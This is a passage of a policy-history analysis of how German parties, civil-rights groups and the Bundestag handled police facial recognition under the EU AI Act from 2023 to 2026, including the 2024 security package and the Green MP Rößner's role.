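The SPD had already welcomed the deal. In *Europäischer Rechtsrahmen für Künstliche Intelligenz verabschiedet*, on 10 December, Marvi and Zorn (2023) presented the EU as the first in the world to regulate AI comprehensively. Both had been sceptical about biometrics at times, and Zorn asked on 13 December whether Germany would tighten the rules. When the governments later voted on the finished text, Marvi and Zorn said in *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act* that they were relieved the German government was now united behind it. They argued that people needed the Act to protect them from discrimination, "broad surveillance" and manipulation. Their argument is reasonable if the alternative was no EU law, because the Act does restrict live searches, but it is less convincing for recorded footage.

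The European Parliament's negotiators had given up more than the German government had, since their mandate had been stricter on both live and recorded images. Parliament's announcement of the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, listed a "limitation" on police use of biometric identification among the results. In its statement *EU AI Act* (2023), EDRi acknowledged that the deal contained some protections for fundamental rights but thought it too soon to celebrate.

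Svenja Hahn of the FDP, who had followed the negotiations for her group in the European Parliament, went further. By January 2024 she was leading her party's opposition to the text, especially to its provisions on biometric recognition in public spaces, and used the word "unspeakable", according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024). Her party was part of the German government, so the coalition was now divided over the result. Hahn, a liberal, and Jarzombek, a conservative, criticised the biometric provisions more sharply than either of the Greens who spoke in the committee.

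The European Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024, and the Council followed in May. The records consulted contain no statement by Rößner on the police exceptions up to that point.

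## From 2024: whether Germany should ban what the AI Act permits

The coalition could still have kept its 2021 promise after the EU agreed on the AI Act. The Act generally stops member states from adding their own rules, because it is meant to create a single market, but it lets them set stricter rules on biometric identification. From March 2024, civil-rights groups and the Left pressed the Bundestag to do so. That autumn, the coalition instead tried to give the police a new way to search for faces.

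### What German law could still forbid

The European Commission explained the legal position in its written answers to the Digital Affairs Committee, *Stellungnahme der Europäischen Kommission zum Fragenkatalog* (2024). Germany did not have to do anything to keep live police searches illegal, because the prohibition in Article 5 applies directly in every member state, and a country's police can use the exceptions only if that country passes a law allowing it.

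The Bundestag would have had to act to restrict retrospective identification in recorded footage. The AI Act permits it under conditions, so the Act does not stop police who have a legal basis in national law. The Commission confirmed that member states may adopt stricter laws. Germany could have limited such searches to serious crimes, as the Green member Tobias Bacherle had wanted in 2023, or banned them.

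Kilian Groß, who headed the Commission's AI policy unit, told the committee that national rules may restrict how people use an AI system but not whether a company may sell it, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024). A German ban on police searches would stay within that limit because it would restrict only use.

Relying on the prohibition in Article 5 has a weakness because a later majority can lift it with an ordinary police law. A later majority could also repeal a German ban, but it would have to do so openly before giving the police new powers.

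### The open letter and the Left's motion

On 13 March 2024, the day the European Parliament approved the AI Act, seventeen organisations asked the Bundestag to ban all remote biometric identification in Germany. They included Amnesty International and the Chaos Computer Club, but also the Catholic charity Caritas and a federation of legal aid groups for football fans. In their open letter, AlgorithmWatch's *Menschenrechte schützen* (2024), they argued that since the coalition had not achieved a complete ban in Brussels, it now had to pass a national one.

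They also gave a reason that does not depend on the coalition agreement. In the current political climate, they wrote, democratic forces had to minimise the opportunities for institutions to abuse their power. They seem to have meant that safeguards such as a court order depend on the people who apply them, and that a future government would inherit any equipment this one installed. This is a serious argument against even narrow exceptions. But the signatories did not discuss the cases that make exceptions attractive, such as finding a kidnapped child or identifying a robber whose face is the only clue. A ban on "every form" would apply in both cases.

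A week later, Domscheit-Berg and other Left members of the Bundestag introduced a motion asking the government for a bill to ban remote biometric identification and emotion recognition in public spaces. They also wanted the government to seek an EU-wide moratorium on both live and retrospective identification. The bill would have covered both uses that Rößner had wanted to ban in November 2023, although she had not said whether German law should ban them if EU law did not.

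In its motion, the Left also endorsed the Austrian government's objection that rules on police surveillance did not belong in a law regulating a market. It argued that the rules would differ from country to country anyway, because the AI Act leaves so much to national legislation, so Germany might as well choose strict ones. According to the motion, several members of all three coalition parties had already publicly supported tighter national rules.

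The Act allows live searches for suspects only for a list of crimes, and the police can start a search before applying for approval only in an emergency. The Left's members overstated these powers when they wrote that the police could search live for anyone merely suspected of a crime, and that a judge's approval could come afterwards. Their criticism of retrospective identification was more accurate, since the police need no authorisation under the Act to identify an unknown suspect for the first time.

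### What the experts told the committee

On 15 May 2024, Rößner chaired a public hearing of the Digital Affairs Committee on Germany's room for manoeuvre. The parliamentary groups had sent the experts a joint list of questions. In the third, they asked how Germany could use the right to adopt stricter rules on live and retrospective identification to protect fundamental rights, which laws the rules should go into and what they should say, "etwa im Hinblick auf ein ausnahmsloses Verbot" (for instance with regard to a ban without exceptions). Because the list was joint, the question cannot be attributed to Rößner or to the Greens alone.

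Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann of AlgorithmWatch wanted Germany to ban biometric identification throughout public space, without exceptions. He said the technology turned everyone into a walking QR code, and that the mere existence of the equipment would deter people from activities such as going to a demonstration. He also argued that such identification was already illegal in Germany because no German law authorised it, and that the law implementing the AI Act should make this unmistakable.

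Domscheit-Berg asked Vieth-Ditlmann why retrospective identification was as serious as live identification. He said he saw no logical distinction between them, because both intimidated people and carried the same risks of abuse and discrimination. He thought searching recordings was worse in some respects, because the police have time to analyse them more thoroughly and can compile profiles of people's behaviour, and because the possibility of a later search is a reason to keep footage longer.

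These are good reasons to regulate retrospective identification strictly, but they do not show that it is equivalent to real-time identification. Searching one recording of a robbery for one face does not create a profile of anyone's movements, and a short storage limit would reduce the incentive to hoard footage. The argument is strongest when applied to sweeping searches of long recordings.

Lina Ehrig, speaking for the Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband (vzbv), the federation of German consumer organisations, said Germany should use data protection law to ban face recognition by private operators as well. She did not say whether the police should keep any exceptions. Private video surveillance, she said, was already spreading unchecked and regularly topped the data protection authorities' complaint statistics. People could in theory demand to see the recordings or have them deleted, but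 hardly anyone managed to do so in practice. She expected face recognition to make this worse.

Vieth-Ditlmann thought data protection law already prohibited this, because shops and petrol stations had neither the customers' consent nor a sufficient legitimate interest. He wanted the Bundestag to make the ban explicit and to include public bodies other than the police, such as schools and universities. If he was right, a new statute would change the law little, but it could still help with the problem Ehrig described, because an authority enforcing an explicit ban would not have to weigh a shop's interests in each case.

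The Commission set out what the AI Act allowed and left the decision to Germany, without recommending a ban or advising against one.

Bacherle asked David Roth-Isigkeit, a professor of public law in Speyer, how Germany could use its freedom as fully as possible in light of the coalition agreement, and in which laws. Roth-Isigkeit agreed with Vieth-Ditlmann that the police currently had no adequate legal basis. He said the Bundestag could ban private use at any time, preferably in the Federal Data Protection Act. He added, as the others had not, that police use was harder to regulate because Germany's sixteen federal states are responsible for averting danger and could create their own powers within the limits of the AI Act.

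So if the Bundestag did nothing, live searches would not necessarily stay illegal throughout Germany, since any state could pass the law needed to use the exceptions. This matters in practice because Frankfurt's police, who now run a live system, are a state force. Roth-Isigkeit suggested that the federal government might instead use its authority over criminal law, which he called a somewhat creative solution. He presumably meant making forbidden identification a criminal offence in every state.

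### Rößner as chair and as questioner

In her introduction as chair, Rößner said that many countries would look to the EU's rules, so it was all the more important to implement them well. She said that companies needed legal certainty and little bureaucracy so that innovation remained possible, and that Germany needed a powerful supervisory authority. She mentioned that the rules on prohibited systems would apply after six months but did not say what they prohibited. She told Roth-Isigkeit that his time was up while he was answering Bacherle, then let him add a final sentence, in which he made his suggestion about criminal law.

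Rößner also asked questions for the Greens in both rounds. In the first, she asked Ehrig what an advisory council on AI would do and which authority should supervise the AI Act, and asked Groß whether he thought such a council would be useful. In the second, she asked Roth-Isigkeit whether a central federal authority would require a constitutional amendment. She also asked how "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test AI under official supervision, could help start-ups while protecting fundamental rights.

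None of her questions was about biometrics, although Ehrig had just called for a ban on private face recognition. Rößner then handed over to Bacherle, who used the rest of the Greens' time to ask about it. The two may have divided the topics between them, as in the plenary debate of October 2023. If so, her silence is little evidence of how important she thought the subject was.

### The security package of autumn 2024

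On 23 August 2024, an attacker killed three people and injured eight in Solingen. The government responded with a "security package" on asylum, knives and police powers, which the three coalition groups introduced in the Bundestag as two bills. One of the new powers would have let the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police compare a face with pictures from the internet.

Suppose investigators have a photograph of a murder suspect but no name. Software would compare the face with pictures online, such as a holiday photo on a social network or a picture of a concert crowd. If one matched, the page it came from might reveal the suspect's name or whereabouts. The search would be retrospective, but it would cover far more people than a police database. At the hypothetical error rate used earlier, a search through pictures of a billion different people would produce about 1,000 false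 matches. Investigators would need other evidence to narrow these down.

The searches might also have conflicted with the AI Act. To search so many pictures quickly, the police or a company working for them would probably have to collect the faces in advance and store their templates. Article 5 prohibits using AI to do this indiscriminately. The police would have needed a method that avoided this, such as searching only a limited set of pages each time.

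The bill is also in some tension with the coalition agreement, in which the parties promised a right to anonymity on the internet. A search like this could identify someone who had never put her picture online, from a photo a stranger took in the street. The agreement's promise on "biometric recognition in public spaces" does not obviously extend to websites, and the government could say, as it did in 2023, that investigating a particular crime is not surveillance.

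Nancy Faeser, the Social Democratic interior minister, defended the package in the Bundestag on 18 October. According to the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2024), she said face recognition would help the police identify and locate terrorists, murderers and rapists. She also said the coalition had re-examined the measures and made them more precise so that they would stand up in court.

Konstantin von Notz, speaking for the Greens, was much harsher about the original draft. He described it as a boundless power combined with a boundless database and "a bit of AI", and said the Greens would not accept such a rule. Conservative members interrupted to ask who had introduced the bill. The Greens' group was one of the three that had introduced it.

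Von Notz then listed the limits that the coalition groups had negotiated after a public hearing in September. The police could use the power only for the most serious crimes, and only the head of the authority could order a search. They could not compare faces with live material such as video streams, and they had to log each search. Independent researchers were to evaluate the power. The government also had to issue a regulation explaining how the technology would work before anyone could use it, and had to consult the federal data protection commissioner when drafting the regulation.

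The FDP-Fraktion's *Infopapier zu den Änderungen im Sicherheitspaket* (2024), too, counted the new police powers among the critical parts of the package.

Sixteen Greens explained in a joint statement, *Persönliche Erklärung zum Sicherheitspaket*, why they would vote for the package despite their doubts. According to Khan, the first draft had been unacceptable, and they still thought the government's general approach was wrong. But they welcomed the narrower list of crimes, which included murder and aggravated robbery, and the protection of witnesses and victims from searches. They wrote that the police could use biometric recognition only if there were no data protection concerns. This seems too optimistic, because von Notz had described a duty to consult the commissioner ("im Benehmen"), which does not give the commissioner a veto under German law. The signatories also admitted that they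 agreed to the package partly because of its importance for the coalition, as the chancellor had stressed how much it mattered to him.

Another Green, Müller-Gemmeke (2024), was blunter in *Persönliche Erklärung*, where she called the new powers highly problematic for civil rights and said she would vote for the counter-terrorism bill against her personal conviction.

### The votes, and Rößner's absence

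The Bundestag passed the bill on internal security and asylum by 357 votes to 289, with eight abstentions, and the counter-terrorism bill by 367 to 280, with four abstentions. Three Greens voted against the counter-terrorism bill and two abstained. Those who opposed it included three members of the Digital Affairs Committee from the coalition parties: Rößner's deputy Anna Kassautzki of the SPD, Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP and Sabine Grützmacher, one of the three Greens. Bacherle voted in favour.

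Rößner did not vote on either bill. The Bundestag's records do not list her among the yes votes, no votes or abstentions in the first five roll-calls that day. These included votes on knife law and a CDU/CSU resolution, so she was probably away rather than avoiding the police powers in particular. Dozens of members submitted written explanations of their votes, but she did not, nor did she sign the joint statement by the sixteen Greens. Her absence therefore does not show whether she supported or opposed the new powers.

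The conservatives voted against both bills, but not out of concern for civil rights. Andrea Lindholz of the CDU/CSU called the search of internet pictures overdue and complained that the coalition groups had further narrowed an already small power by restricting it to particularly serious crimes and requiring an order from the head of the authority. The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, met on the same day, according to Land Berlin's *Ergebnisliste mit Abstimmungsverhalten des Landes Berlin* (2024). The FDP's *Wir lassen weitere Schritte folgen* (2024) reported that the states led by the CDU and CSU refused there to approve the wider powers for the security authorities. If those states shared Lindholz's objections, the police did not get the new power because the states thought it too weak.

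The coalition broke up in November 2024 without passing a national ban on live or retrospective identification. Rößner left the Bundestag in 2025. The next government, formed by the CDU/CSU and the SPD, revived in its coalition agreement the plan to match faces with pictures from the internet. The Greens, by then in opposition, introduced a motion on biometric surveillance in October 2025 and supported one by the Left in 2026.
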